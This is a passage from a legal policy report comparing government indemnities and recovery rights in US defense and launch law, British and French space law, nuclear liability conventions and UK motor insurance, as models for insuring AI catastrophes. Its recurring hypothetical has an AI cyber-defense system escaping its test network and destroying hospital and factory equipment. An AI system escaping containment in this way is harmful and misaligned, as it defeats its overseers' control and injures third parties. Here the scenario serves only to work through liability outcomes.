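The words about subrogation block the most obvious way for the government to recover its money. If the government took over a victim's claim and sued the contractor, the contractor could recover the amount from the government under the indemnity. The anti-subrogation rule would probably lead to the same result, but the clause makes it explicit.

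Negligence has no effect on the contractor's cover, even if it is gross.

### Whether the government really has to pay for deliberate misconduct

The executive order behind paragraph (d) supports this reading. *Executive Order 11610* (Nixon, 1971) authorized indemnities for losses caused by a contractor's negligence or wrongful acts. Where senior people had committed willful misconduct, the order withdrew cover only for direct claims by the United States and damage to the contractor's own property, so outsiders' claims remained covered.

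Commentators have described the rule inconsistently. Grad follows the text closely when he discusses the order and the clause, including the exception for subrogation. But in a summary of several federal indemnity laws, he writes that they generally do not cover claims caused by a contractor's willful misconduct. Briefing Papers (2007), a publication for lawyers in the field, likewise states that the 85-804 indemnity does not cover claims resulting from willful misconduct by principal officials. These brief summaries do not fit the wording of paragraph (d) if "claims" includes claims by outsiders.

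Paragraph (f) provides a stronger objection. The government pays nothing unless the agency head finds the amount "just and reasonable", and an agency head might refuse to make that finding for harm that an executive caused deliberately. But the finding concerns the amount, and Grad considers such requirements somewhat superfluous because a payment that meets the other conditions is very likely to be reasonable.

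The government can still sue for damage to its own property after willful misconduct by one of the contractor's principal officials. It could also argue that the misconduct breached the contract and seek the money it paid victims as damages. That claim would be the government's own, so the subrogation exception would not clearly protect the contractor. The argument appears to be untested, and a court might reject it as an attempt to take back what the government promised in paragraph (b).

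### The KBR indemnity in Iraq

A case from the Iraq war nearly tested the government's promise. In 2003 KBR, then part of Halliburton, was working at the Qarmat Ali water treatment plant under an Army contract to restore Iraqi oil production. Houston Press' *Declassified KBR Contract Shows How It Gets a Free Pass* reports that about 1,000 soldiers and civilian Army employees were exposed to a highly toxic chemical there. Members of the National Guard sued, alleging that KBR knew about the chemical and failed to protect them. KBR denied wrongdoing.

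The indemnity in KBR's contract was classified until the Defense Department released it under pressure from Congress. The watchdog group POGO then reported that the indemnity covered all injuries and deaths at the plant, even those caused by KBR's willful misconduct. In *KBR May Be Abusing Indemnification Provision in Iraq Contract*, POGO estimates that taxpayers could have owed more than $150 million and warns that such broad coverage could encourage recklessness. In a letter reported in Mother Jones' *Does KBR Have a Secret Get-out-of-Court-Free Card?* (2010), the Army secretary wrote that the indemnity would not necessarily relieve KBR of liability. He also wrote that no other company's Army contract for services in a contingency operation since 2001 had included one.

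An Oregon jury awarded the soldiers $85 million. Crowell & Moring's *NDAA Shines Spotlight On Contractor Indemnification* reports that Congress responded by adopting an amendment from Senator Ron Wyden, who said it would stop taxpayers from paying for contractors' negligent and willful acts. But the standard clause still has its 1984 wording in the edition that took effect in March 2026. The verdict also did not settle what the government owed. KBR (2015) announced that an appeals court had vacated the resulting $81 million judgment because the Oregon court had no jurisdiction over the company.

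Contractors have used the indemnity more since Grad wrote. He found no claims under it in the previous five years, and the officials he asked could not recall any earlier ones. GAO's *Environmental Cleanup* (1994) describes a $5 million indemnification for cleanup at a plant in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, and indemnity clauses in cleanup contracts for 20 Army ammunition plants. Crowell & Moring's *Jurisdiction Found Over 85-804 Indemnification Clause Breach Claims* (2006) reports that a military contract appeals board decided in 2006 that it could hear Boeing's claims under such clauses for the cost of groundwater pollution and related lawsuits. That decision makes it harder for an agency to treat its refusal to pay as final. But these cases are about pollution, so they are weak evidence of how the government would behave after a sudden disaster with thousands of victims.

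### An AI company with a defense indemnity

Suppose an AI company builds a cyber-defense system for the Defense Department. The contract includes the standard clause and defines the system's escape from its test network as an unusually hazardous risk. The safety team warns the chief executive in writing that the system will probably escape during the next test, and he orders the test anyway. The system escapes and destroys equipment in hospitals and factories, whose owners have valid claims for $3 billion. It also destroys $200 million of government equipment and $100 million of the company's own. The company has $500 million of liability insurance and another $1 billion to pay claims.

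If the executive's decision was willful misconduct, the insurer pays the owners of the hospitals and factories $500 million and the government pays them $2.5 billion. The company contributes nothing to the government's payment. It bears the $100 million loss of its own equipment, and the government can try to recover $200 million from it for government equipment. If the executive was careless, the government also covers both equipment losses. Willful misconduct therefore costs the company at most $300 million more than carelessness does, in a disaster costing $3.3 billion.

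The government might have to pay even more if the policyholder caused the harm deliberately, since liability policies often exclude such harm. If the insurer refused to pay for that reason, the government would probably owe the full $3 billion, because it covers what insurance does not.

An agency that wanted to recover its payments would have to change paragraph (d). A repayment promise elsewhere in the contract might have no effect, because the government's duty to indemnify applies "regardless of any other provisions of this contract". Deleting the exception for subrogation would help, but the anti-subrogation rule might still defeat the claim. It would be safer to add to paragraph (d) an express promise that the company will repay whatever the government pays outsiders because of a principal official's willful misconduct. Victims would still be covered, though the company would probably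 ask for a higher contract price.

The existing rules protect the government mainly through conditions that apply before it signs an indemnity. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Extraordinary Contractual Actions and the SAFETY Act* forbids agencies to use Public Law 85-804 in a way that encourages "carelessness and laxity". Only the head of the agency can approve an indemnity, and the agency head may require the company to carry a set amount of insurance. The contracting officer must also submit a statement that the company is complying with applicable government safety requirements. For AI, this condition is only as strict as the safety requirements that exist when the parties sign.

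The cyber-defense system might also qualify as anti-terrorism technology. The Defense Secretary would then have to consider the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that protects sellers of such technology from liability, and find that an indemnity was necessary for timely and effective military or intelligence activities.

### The launch indemnity

Companies that launch rockets from the United States need a license from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and normally have to buy insurance against outsiders' claims. The FAA sets the amount by estimating the largest loss that is reasonably probable. Section 50915 of title 51 of the U.S. Code, *Paying claims exceeding liability insurance and financial responsibility requirements*, provides for the government to pay successful claims above that amount, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. The launch company and anyone else who is liable remain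 responsible for claims above that ceiling.

The government can pay under the launch indemnity only if Congress provides the money, whereas agencies can grant the defense indemnity without regard to the amounts Congress has appropriated. After a launch disaster, the Transportation Department surveys the damage and reports to Congress. Once a court determination indicates that claims may exceed the required insurance, the president has 90 days to propose a compensation plan. If the plan needs new money or authority, the Senate must consider it within 60 days of continuous session, with debate limited to ten hours, but does not have to approve it.

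*U.S. Space Launch and Reentry "Indemnification"*, a lawyer's article in Ground Based Space Matters, argues that the US launch indemnity is not really an indemnity, because an offer to vote on payment guarantees nothing. Congress might refuse, for example, to pay for an accident caused by a foreign company launching from the United States. The article gives an inflation-adjusted ceiling of $2.7 billion, based on calculations that were already a few years old. The figure is probably nearer $4 billion today.

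The official online text still gives September 30, 2025 as the last day for qualifying license applications. SpaceNews reported in December 2024 that the final defense authorization bill extended the indemnity to September 2028, and the bill became law later that month.

The government may not pay any part of a claim for harm that results from the licensee's willful misconduct. If the licensee was only negligent, the government can pay, and the section gives it no right to recover the money, however serious the negligence.

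The exclusion could also hurt innocent companies. The indemnity protects the licensee's contractors, subcontractors and customers as well as the licensee. But the exclusion depends on what caused the harm, apparently regardless of which company the victims sue. If the licensee launched despite a known fault and the victims of the crash sued an engine supplier, the government apparently could not pay the claim. Willful misconduct by the supplier alone would not trigger the exclusion, because the section mentions only the licensee and anyone to whom the license has passed.

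Suppose Congress had copied this section for AI and required the cyber-defense company to carry its $500 million of insurance. If the chief executive was only careless, the insurer would pay $500 million and the government could pay the remaining $2.5 billion. Congress would have to appropriate the money, and might need to pass separate legislation for anything above $1.5 billion, because the limit on the president's plan is not adjusted for inflation. If the executive's decision was willful misconduct, the government could not pay anything. The hospitals and factories would collect at most $500 million from the insurer and $1 billion from the company, leaving them $1.5 billion short.

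The Transportation Department may also pay a successful claim without waiting for losses to exceed the required insurance, if the claim is uninsured because of an exclusion that is usual for that type of policy. This helps a launch company that cannot buy some minor part of its cover. But if AI exclusions became usual in liability policies, an AI statute with the same provision could make the government the first payer instead of the last.

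Grad describes an older rule under the Price-Anderson Act: willful misconduct by a government contractor removed the indemnity for an ordinary nuclear incident, but not for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The rule protected victims when the contractor was least likely to be able to pay them. An AI law could similarly deny indemnity for willful misconduct when the developer could afford the losses. For larger losses, the government could pay the victims and then seek to recover the money from the developer.

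### NASA's optional exclusions

Two other space laws let NASA choose its exclusions contract by contract. One of them, *Insurance and indemnification* (section 20138 in the U.S. Code), allows the agency to indemnify users of a space vehicle against outsiders' claims that the users' insurance does not cover. NASA may exclude claims resulting from the user's "actual negligence or willful misconduct". If it does, the indemnity covers only claims that do not result from the user's own fault, such as strict liability claims.

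A 2017 provision, *Indemnification; NASA launch services and reentry services* (U.S. Code section 20148), covers companies that provide launches to NASA, but only for activities that do not need an FAA license. NASA may exclude willful misconduct by the provider or its contractors and subcontractors, so an innocent provider could lose its cover because of a supplier's deliberate act. NASA and the provider must also waive most claims against each other for damage to their own property and harm to their own employees. Payment again depends on Congress. NASA may still use Public Law 85-804 instead, and Grad reports that NASA's indemnity under that law began only above the contractor's insurance or $500 million, whichever was larger.

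If the cyber-defense company had an indemnity modeled on section 20138 and the agency had included the negligence exclusion, the victims could collect only from the insurance and the company's $1 billion, even if the chief executive had merely been careless. If the agency had included no exclusions, the government would pay the $2.5 billion that the insurance did not cover, even if he had acted deliberately. The victims would have had no say in the contract and might not have known it existed.

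### British and French space law

Britain comes closer to pay-and-recover. Under UN treaties, the British state is liable when its space objects cause damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, and for damage in orbit if it is at fault. British law then requires the licensed operator to indemnify the government, the reverse of the American arrangements. The state pays the foreign victims and can reclaim the money from the operator up to a limit. The UK Space Agency's *Written ministerial statement on laying the departmental minute*, from November 2026, gives the usual limit for satellite operators as €60 million, or about £50 million, and they must carry insurance for that amount. The government pays anything above it.

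European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight* reports that the Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025, which took effect on February 18, 2026, requires every operator license to include a limit. Before then, a limit was optional. A space lawyer quoted in the article argues that operators still carry a meaningful risk, but one they can insure.

The limit applies "except in prescribed cases or circumstances", according to the UK Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The exceptions appear to include gross negligence and willful misconduct, but anyone copying the rule would need to check the Space Industry Regulations 2021.

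The government also plans to reduce what operators owe. For license applications received after December 1, 2026, the default limit for operations in orbit is £50 million. The limit falls to £20 million if the operator meets one of two criteria, which reflect the government's priorities of security and sustainability in space, and to zero if the operator meets both. Operators of some missions to the moon or to service satellites will owe nothing. The UK Space Agency expects these measures to cost an average of about £700,000 a year, plus £900,000 a year for each application for a large constellation, although it expects them to cost nothing in nearly every year. No one has yet claimed for damage by a British-licensed space object, so the state's right to recover is also untested.

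The new limits reward operators for taking precautions, which an AI law could also do. But the government introduced the limits partly because operators had complained that British rules were uncompetitive. A country competing to attract AI developers would face similar pressure to lower the amount it could recover from them.

No treaty makes states liable for AI disasters abroad. If one did, and Britain applied the same rules to AI, a disaster causing £3 billion of damage in other countries would cost the developer up to £50 million and taxpayers £2.95 billion. If willful misconduct removed the limit and the developer had £1 billion, the state could recover that £1 billion and taxpayers would bear the other £2 billion. In both cases the state would first pay the foreign claims in full.

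French law appears to let the state recover what it pays from the operator and to exclude intentional fault from the state's guarantee, although the wording of articles 14 and 15 of the 2008 act on space operations needs checking. If the French state has paid for damage under the treaties, it may claim the money back from the operator, up to a cap that does not apply to intentional fault. Victims may also sue the operator directly, and the state guarantees payment above the cap unless the fault was intentional. After deliberate misconduct, a foreign government that claimed under the treaties would therefore be paid by the French state, while victims who sued the operator could collect only what the operator and its insurers could pay.

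## Who can be pursued under the Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions

Under the nuclear liability treaties, the company that operates the plant is liable for an accident, and victims generally cannot sue anyone else. Lawyers call this channeling, and Trout borrows it in proposing to make AI developers exclusively liable. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers sixteen mostly Western European countries. The Vienna Convention of 1963 has more members, including many in Eastern Europe and Latin America. Neither convention gives the state a general right to recover compensation from an operator at fault. A state that wants this right must get it from a supplementary treaty or write it into its own law.

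### What the operator and the state must pay

Suppose a defective valve at a nuclear plant releases radiation that causes €1 billion of damage. The current text of the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) allows victims to claim only from the operator, or from its insurer if national law permits. They must prove that the accident caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. Apart from claims under some older transport treaties, they cannot sue the valve maker, the builder of the plant or the company that maintained it. They also cannot avoid the convention's limits by suing the operator for ordinary negligence.

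Member countries must set the operator's liability at no less than €700 million per accident, although they may go down to €70 million for low-risk installations and €80 million for transport. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security for that amount, and an insurer must give the authorities at least two months' notice before cancelling. If the security is missing or too small, the country where the plant is located must cover the shortfall, up to a limit of at least €700 million.

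The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), the explanatory text that the member countries adopted, gives the example of a bankrupt insurer. If that happened in the valve case and national law limited the operator's liability to €700 million, the state would have to ensure that victims received that amount. The Paris Convention would not require anyone to pay the other €300 million.

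The operator has few defenses. It is liable even if a natural disaster or terrorist attack caused the accident. It is not liable for an accident directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection, because the drafters considered those events the responsibility of the state as a whole. National law may also let a court reduce the compensation of a victim who was grossly negligent or meant to cause damage.

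### Article 6(f) and the operator's own claims

Article 6(f) of the Paris Convention limits whom the operator can pursue once it has paid the victims. The operator can recover only from an individual who acted, or failed to act, with intent to cause nuclear damage, or from anyone who has expressly accepted such recourse in a contract. The article gives the state no claim against the operator, even a culpable one.

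The exception for intent applies only to the individual who meant to cause the damage. If an employee of the valve maker had sabotaged the valve, the operator could pursue the employee but not the company, because the drafters deliberately excluded the usual rule that employers are liable for their staff. The employee's assets would cover little of a €700 million loss. The operator's insurer could not pursue the valve maker either, because it takes over the operator's rights by subrogation and the operator has none against the valve maker.

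| Claim after a nuclear accident | Position under the Paris Convention |
|---|---|
| Victim against operator | Allowed without proof of fault |
| Victim against supplier | Barred, apart from some transport treaties |
| Operator against supplier | Allowed only if a contract expressly provides for it |
| Operator against an individual who intended the damage | Allowed |
| State against operator | Left to national law |

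Article X of the Vienna Convention contains the matching rule, and Article VII requires the state to fund claims that the operator's insurance cannot meet. The 1997 revision appears to let a state that has paid out public money share in the operator's right of recourse. But that right applies only against a saboteur or a company that had agreed to pay, so a careless operator would still owe the state nothing under Article X.

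The Paris Convention lets national law decide whether public health insurance, social security or workers' compensation schemes that have paid for nuclear injuries can reclaim the money from the operator. Under the Nuclear Energy Agency's explanatory text, each country also regulates relations between the operator and its insurer "or other financial guarantor", including the guarantor's recourse against the operator. A state that pays because the operator's insurance has failed is in much the same position as a guarantor, so national law can probably regulate its recourse too, although the text does not mention the state specifically.

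A state that had paid victims voluntarily could perhaps also recover through subrogation, because the courts must hear claims from anyone who has acquired a victim's rights by subrogation or assignment. Its claim would be subject to the operator's liability limit and to the time limits on victims' claims, which are normally thirty years for injury or death and ten years for other damage.

### The drafters' reasons for channeling

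The drafters chose strict liability because nuclear power was unusually dangerous and so complex that victims would struggle to prove negligence. They thought the operator was best placed to keep the plant safe and that people living nearby could not protect themselves. But they also wanted to protect the operator from an excessive burden and to exempt builders and suppliers from liability altogether.

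The Paris and Vienna conventions exempt suppliers mainly for insurance reasons. If victims could sue every company that had worked on a plant, each would need its own cover against a nuclear disaster, which would be hard to find. Channeling liability to the operator lets insurers put all their capacity behind one policy. It also avoids a long series of suits and countersuits over who was to blame.

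The bar on the operator's recourse has the same rationale. If the operator could pay the victims and then sue the valve maker for €700 million, the valve maker would have to insure against a risk that the operator's policy already covered. Customers would pay for both policies, but victims would receive no more money.

This argument is strongest when the operator's insurance covers the whole loss. If the damage is €5 billion and the policy pays €700 million, a second policy held by the valve maker could pay for damage that nobody else has covered, so it would not duplicate the operator's. The drafters' reasoning also largely leaves out carelessness by suppliers, who have less reason to be careful if nobody can sue them. Contracts, safety regulation and the fear of losing customers have to keep them careful instead.

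### Recovering public money from an operator at fault

The clearest treaty provision for state recovery is in the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1997 *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*. The convention adds international public funds to the compensation available under national law. The country where the plant stands normally ensures the first 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or roughly $400 million. Member countries then contribute the international funds, mostly in proportion to their reactor capacity.

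Article IX deals with recovering this money. Its first paragraph requires member countries to let the contributors benefit from any recourse the operator has. Again, this means claims against saboteurs and companies that have agreed to pay. Under the second paragraph, which matters more for pay-and-recover, the law of the country where the plant stands "may provide for the recovery of public funds" from the operator "if the damage results from fault on his part". The country whose courts hear the case can bring both kinds of claim on behalf of all the countries that contributed.

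The convention does not define fault, so a legislature could apparently allow recovery for ordinary carelessness or require more serious fault. A country could also decide not to allow recovery. The other contributors depend on that decision even though some of the money is theirs. A government with a national nuclear industry to protect may be reluctant to create a claim that would partly benefit foreign treasuries. An AI treaty with a shared fund could avoid this problem by requiring every member to allow recovery from a developer at fault.

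Recovery for fault could also make the operator pay more than its liability limit. Suppose national law limits the operator's liability to 300 million special drawing rights, the damage is 500 million and the member countries pay the remaining 200 million. Victims cannot claim more than 300 million from the operator, however careless it was. But if national law uses the option in Article IX, the contributing countries could apparently recover their 200 million from the operator, which they could not do through subrogation.

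The United Kingdom had not joined the convention when the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office presented the text to Parliament in June 2025 (*Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, 2025).

Paris Convention members have their own supplementary treaty, the Brussels Supplementary Convention of 1963, which also adds public funds. It is generally thought to contain a similar option to recover those funds from an operator at fault. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Liability and Transport* (2023) lists three protocols amending the treaty, the latest in 2004, so anyone relying on the option should check whether it remains and how it is now worded.

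### German and Swiss law

Germany combines a state indemnity with a right to recover from the operator. Its atomic energy act, the *Atomgesetz* (1959), as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, normally sets no upper limit on the operator's liability for accidents in Germany. If the operator's financial security does not cover or cannot meet the claims, the federal government must indemnify the operator up to €2.5 billion. Whatever the security pays is deducted from that maximum, so if it pays €1 billion, the government owes at most €1.5 billion.

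Section 37 of the act then appears to let the government recover its payments from the operator on any of these grounds:

- the operator, or its legal representatives if it is a company, caused the damage intentionally or through gross negligence (roughly, extreme carelessness)
- the operator broke its duties to report claims and cooperate with the government
- the government had to pay because the operator's financial security was smaller than the authorities had required

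The grounds are worth confirming in the current text of section 37. The section shows how to avoid the anti-subrogation problem by reserving the right of recovery in the same statute that creates the indemnity.

An AI law could also usefully allow recovery from a developer that lacked the required financial security, because this would be easy to prove. If a developer bought $2 billion of insurance when its license required $5 billion, showing the shortfall would take little more than comparing the policy with the license. Proving gross negligence could take years and require access to the developer's internal records.

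The duties to cooperate require the operator to tell the responsible ministry at once if the indemnity is likely to be needed, report claims and investigations, answer the ministry's questions, and follow its instructions in negotiations and litigation. The operator also usually needs the ministry's consent before it admits or pays a claim. An AI developer under the same rules could not make generous settlements at public expense to improve its reputation.

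The German indemnity, however, is too small as a model for a $100 billion disaster. Suppose an accident causes €4 billion of damage and the operator has only €1 billion of the €2.5 billion of security it should have. The security pays €1 billion and the government pays €1.5 billion. Victims must claim the remaining €1.5 billion from the operator's own assets. If those assets are worth €2 billion and the victims collect first, the government can recover only €500 million. If the government and the victims rank equally, the government's claim reduces what the victims receive.

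Germany also treats war differently from the Paris Convention. For damage within Germany, the operator remains liable for accidents caused by armed conflict or an exceptional natural disaster, but only up to the maximum state indemnity. Victims can therefore still claim against the operator, and the state backs all of the operator's liability. This could be a sensible rule for an AI system that a hostile government steals and uses in an attack, because a complete exemption for hostilities would invite the developer to argue that every serious cyberattack was an act of war.

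Swiss law likewise puts no limit on the operator's liability and requires the operator to have cover for a set amount. The federal government insures some risks that private insurers will not take. The government appears to have recourse against the operator in some cases of serious fault, but the conditions in the Nuclear Energy Liability Act of 2008 need checking before anyone cites the Act as a precedent for AI. Neither country seems to have used its recourse rules after a major accident. The best-known repayments in the nuclear industry, those after Fukushima, do not depend on proving fault.

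### India's claim against suppliers

In 2010 India gave operators a much wider claim than the conventions do. Section 17(b) of the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act let an operator that had paid compensation recover from a supplier whose act had caused the accident. Such acts included supplying equipment with obvious or hidden defects and providing substandard services. In the valve case, an Indian operator could have sued the valve maker even if their contract did not mention recourse and nobody had intended harm.

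The memory of Bhopal influenced the act. A gas leak from a pesticide plant there killed thousands of people in 1984, and Union Carbide, the American parent company, later settled India's claims for $470 million, which many Indians considered far too little. The government also owned the companies that operated India's nuclear plants, so an operator's claim against a supplier would in practice recover public money. Without such a claim, private suppliers might have paid nothing.

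Foreign suppliers objected strongly, even though rules issued in 2011 appear to have let contracts limit the claim to the operator's liability or the value of the contract, whichever was smaller. American and French companies have not built a reactor in India since the act passed, although Russia has continued to supply reactors. The act's liability rule was probably one reason, but high prices and local opposition also held projects back, so it is hard to know how much difference the rule made.

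Some also questioned whether the rule was compatible with the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which India joined in 2016. The convention's annex, which applies to countries outside the Paris and Vienna conventions, allows an operator recourse "only" under a written contract or against an individual who intended the damage. The Indian government maintained that its act complied.

In December 2025 India's parliament replaced the 2010 act with the SHANTI Act, which also opens nuclear power to private companies. The new law appears to keep recourse under a contract and for intentional damage, but to drop the separate claim for defective equipment. If the enacted text confirms this, India has returned to the conventions' position after fifteen years, at a time when it wanted more private investment.

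### An AI developer in the operator's place

The AI developer is not clearly equivalent to the nuclear operator. The operator runs the plant, while the company that designed the reactor is a supplier, which channeling protects. A law that channels liability to the AI developer would instead make the designer liable, and might protect the business that was using the system when it caused the harm.

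That is easiest to justify when the developer runs the model on servers it controls and customers reach it over the internet. The developer then designs the system, monitors its use and can switch it off, so its role resembles those of the reactor designer and the plant operator combined. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer loses most of that control.

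Under nuclear law, a public authority designates the operator, usually the license holder, and courts must accept the decision. This avoids arguments about who the operator is. A regulator could likewise designate an operator for each large AI model. Victims would know whom to claim against, and the developer would know it had to insure.

The rules on transporting nuclear material suggest how liability could move when another company takes over a model. An operator that sends material to another plant remains liable until the receiving operator accepts liability in a written contract or, if the contract does not cover liability, takes charge of the material. Under the Paris Convention, a receiving operator can take over liability only if it has a direct economic interest in the material. This prevents companies from moving liability to an operator in a country with a lower liability limit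 just to save on insurance.

An AI law could similarly keep the original developer liable until another licensed and insured developer took over the model. A company could not escape liability by transferring its model to a subsidiary with no assets. It would also remain liable for a model it had released to the public, because an anonymous user who downloads it is not a licensed developer. Supporters of open models would object that this makes public release almost impossible for anyone who cannot insure against what strangers do with the model, and they would probably be right about the most capable models.

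The Paris Convention's definition of an accident would also work reasonably well for AI. It includes a series of occurrences with the same origin, so a single flaw that caused thousands of failures in different places could count as one event. The convention also treats ordinary damage as nuclear damage if the two can't reasonably be separated. If criminals used an AI model and conventional hacking tools to shut down a power grid, an equivalent rule would spare victims from dividing their losses between the two.

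If two nuclear operators are liable for the same damage, victims can generally claim the full amount from either, up to that operator's limit. For AI, this rule would help victims if two developers' models had both contributed to the attack, but not if only one had and nobody could tell which.

An AI law would need separate wording to let the state recover from the developer. Suppose the law limits the developer's liability to $10 billion, a disaster costs $100 billion and the state pays the other $90 billion. If the law copied only Article 6(f), the state could recover nothing from the developer, even for gross negligence. If the law also adopted the option in Article IX of the supplementary convention, a developer at fault would owe the state $90 billion. A developer worth $50 billion would have $40 billion left after paying its first $10 billion, so the state could collect at most that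 amount.

Insurers would still know from the limit on victims' claims how much cover to provide, and the exception would prevent a careless developer from using that limit to pass its losses to taxpayers.

### Chip makers, cloud hosts and deployers

Strict channeling would exempt the companies that supply the developer's chips and computing power, as well as the businesses that deploy its model in their own products or operations. The argument about duplicate insurance applies to them as it does to valve makers. Without channeling, a chip maker that sells to fifty developers would need insurance against a catastrophe caused by any of them.

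The argument about lawsuits is weaker under pay-and-recover. Channeling spares victims from waiting while several companies blame one another, but once the state has paid the victims, only the state has to wait. A law could therefore channel victims' claims to the developer and still let the state sue other companies. India did something similar when it barred victims from suing suppliers but allowed the operator to sue them.

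There is also more to lose by exempting AI suppliers, because some chip makers and cloud companies are much richer than the developers they serve. Suppose thieves steal a model from a cloud host that had ignored repeated security warnings, and use it to cause $100 billion of damage. The developer can pay $50 billion. If the state may sue only the developer, taxpayers lose at least $50 billion, even if the host could easily pay that amount. But a government might sue a host that had done little wrong just because it is rich, so the state should have to show that the host's own conduct contributed to the disaster.

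The best guide to who should be open to recourse is how much control each company has over the danger. A chip maker usually knows little about what its customers train and cannot stop a model that is already running, so it makes sense to leave chip makers outside the scheme unless they intended harm or agreed to contribute, as Article 6(f) does for nuclear suppliers. A chip maker that knowingly sold to a buyer the government had banned would be a harder case, and the legislature might want an explicit exception for it.

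A cloud host has more control. It secures the machines that store the weights and can cut off a customer, although privacy rules and contracts may prevent it from seeing what the customer is doing. Recourse could depend on whether the host breached a few specific duties, such as protecting the weights and acting on an official order to shut a system down. The host would then know what to insure against and would not be liable for the developer's design decisions.

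Deployers vary the most. A power company that connects an AI system to its grid and removes the human approval step has made the kind of decision a nuclear operator makes, while a small clinic that uses the same model to write letters has not. Making every user liable to the state would discourage ordinary uses and produce thousands of claims too small to be worth pursuing. Limiting recourse to serious fault, such as disabling a safeguard after a warning, would let the state pursue the power company but not the clinic. A deployer may also be harmed by its own carelessness, in which case a court could reduce its compensation, as the Paris Convention allows for a grossly negligent victim.

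An operator can also reach these companies by contract, because Article 6(f) lets it agree on recourse with a supplier. For AI, the result would depend on bargaining power. A small developer could hardly persuade a giant cloud company to accept liability for a catastrophe, but a large developer could impose such a term on thousands of customers. A legislature could combine the Future of Life Institute's ban on shifting liability to customers with freedom to agree on recourse with large suppliers. It could also require the developer to hand over to the state anything it recovered for losses the state had already compensated.

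American nuclear law shows that victims can keep their claims against suppliers without every supplier buying its own insurance. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation has a provision for national laws that have been in force since before 1995 and that leave suppliers legally liable but require someone to indemnify them. The Price-Anderson Act works this way. Lawyers call the arrangement economic channeling because the money comes from one source even though victims may sue several companies. In an American AI law, this arrangement might be easier to reconcile with state tort law than a ban on suing suppliers. But the indemnity would protect a careless cloud host as well as the developer, so the government would have to reserve its right to recover from both.

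## How UK motor insurers pay victims first and recover later

British motor insurers regularly have to compensate the victims of drivers they never agreed to cover, and can then claim the money back from those drivers. A 2018 law extends this approach to self-driving cars and lets the insurer claim from the manufacturer. The ordinary motor rules are in constant use, whereas the space and nuclear recovery rules have hardly been tested. A central body publishes what it pays out and recovers each year under the motor rules.

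### A driver the policy did not cover

Suppose a woman lends her car to a friend her insurance does not cover. He drives carelessly and hits a cyclist, who wins £2 million in damages for a spinal injury. Under Section 151 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, the woman's insurer must pay the whole sum, plus interest and costs. It can then recover the money from the friend, or from the woman because she "caused or permitted" him to use the car.

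The insurer must generally also pay if it had grounds to cancel the policy, for example because the woman had lied about her accident record. If she was driving, it can recover from her whatever it paid beyond what it owed under the policy. That could be the full £2 million, since an insurer entitled to cancel might have owed nothing. The insurer cannot use the driver's lack of a license as a reason not to pay the cyclist, but it can recover the payment from the driver. If the driver was uninsured, the insurer does not have to pay passengers who knew, or had reason to believe, that the car was stolen.

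Two neighboring sections complete the scheme, although their current wording needs checking. Section 148 appears to stop insurers from using certain policy terms against victims, such as limits on the driver's age, the number of passengers or the condition of the car. If an insurer has to pay because of this rule, it can recover the money from the person it covered. Section 152 contains the main exceptions to the insurer's duty to pay. The insurer doesn't have to pay unless it receives notice of the victim's lawsuit within seven days of its start. Since 2019, an insurer deceived into issuing a policy appears to avoid payment only if it obtained a court declaration before the accident.

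Recovery under section 151 depends on a lack of cover, and the insurer does not have to prove serious fault. Even if the woman had good reason to think her friend a careful driver, she owes the insurer £2 million. An AI law could use similar wording against a cloud company that let an unlicensed developer run a dangerous model on its servers. The state would have to prove only that the company permitted this, which would be harsh on a company that reasonably believed the developer had a license.

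The rule on permission causes a problem when the person who gave permission is also the victim. In one English case, a man was injured after letting an uninsured driver use a car. The insurer, Churchill, said he could sue the driver but would have to repay anything Churchill paid him. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that an insurer could not automatically deny compensation in such a case. The same problem could arise if a hospital let an unapproved contractor change its AI system and then suffered losses. An AI statute should therefore specify whether the right to recover money can cancel a victim's compensation.

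Section 151 protects the cyclist from a driver who cannot pay, but she must still win a judgment, which usually means proving that he was negligent. According to Insurance Law Monthly's *Enforcing judgments against insurers*, victims have been able to sue most insurers directly since February 2003, which saves them a second step, but they must still prove their claim. A judgment is hard to get if nobody knows who was driving. Insurance Law Monthly's *Motor insurance* describes *Cameron v Hussain*, a 2017 Court of Appeal case on whether a victim could win a judgment against an unidentified driver and enforce it against the car's insurer. The Supreme Court decided in 2019 that she could not. An AI scheme that required a judgment against the culprit would fail the victims of anonymous criminals in the same way.

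The insurer must pay for death and injury without limit, but for property damage only up to £1.2 million per accident. If a crash destroys £2.4 million of property, each owner generally receives half of their loss. This limit makes little difference in most car crashes, but a similar one would leave businesses with almost no compensation for property damage after an AI disaster.

### The Motor Insurers' Bureau

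If the car were uninsured, the cyclist would claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), a not-for-profit company founded in 1946 (MIB, 2025). Under agreements with the transport secretary, the bureau pays judgments that compulsory insurance should have covered and compensates victims of untraced hit-and-run drivers.

Every company that sells motor insurance in the UK must belong to the bureau and pay a levy based on the amount and type of business it does. According to MIB's *2024 Annual Report and Accounts*, the levy raised £506.6 million that year, about 2 percent of the £22 billion the market collected in premiums. Insured motorists therefore pay most of the cost of accidents caused by uninsured ones.

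The bureau settled the claims of more than 34,000 victims in 2024 and cut the time to settle a claim from 320 days to 271. It refers every settled claim to a recoveries team, which judges whether anyone is worth pursuing. If so, outside recovery agents try to arrange repayment with the driver or whoever else is responsible.

MIB recovers little of the money it pays out. The table combines MIB's 2024 accounts, its *2023 Annual Report and Accounts* and its 2026 business plan. The payments for 2023 and 2024 are the net figures in the accounts plus recoveries.

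| Year | Paid before recoveries | Recovered | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £365 million | £21 million | 5.7% |
| 2024 | £452 million | £17.8 million | 3.9% |
| 2026 (budget) | £456 million | £18 million | 3.9% |

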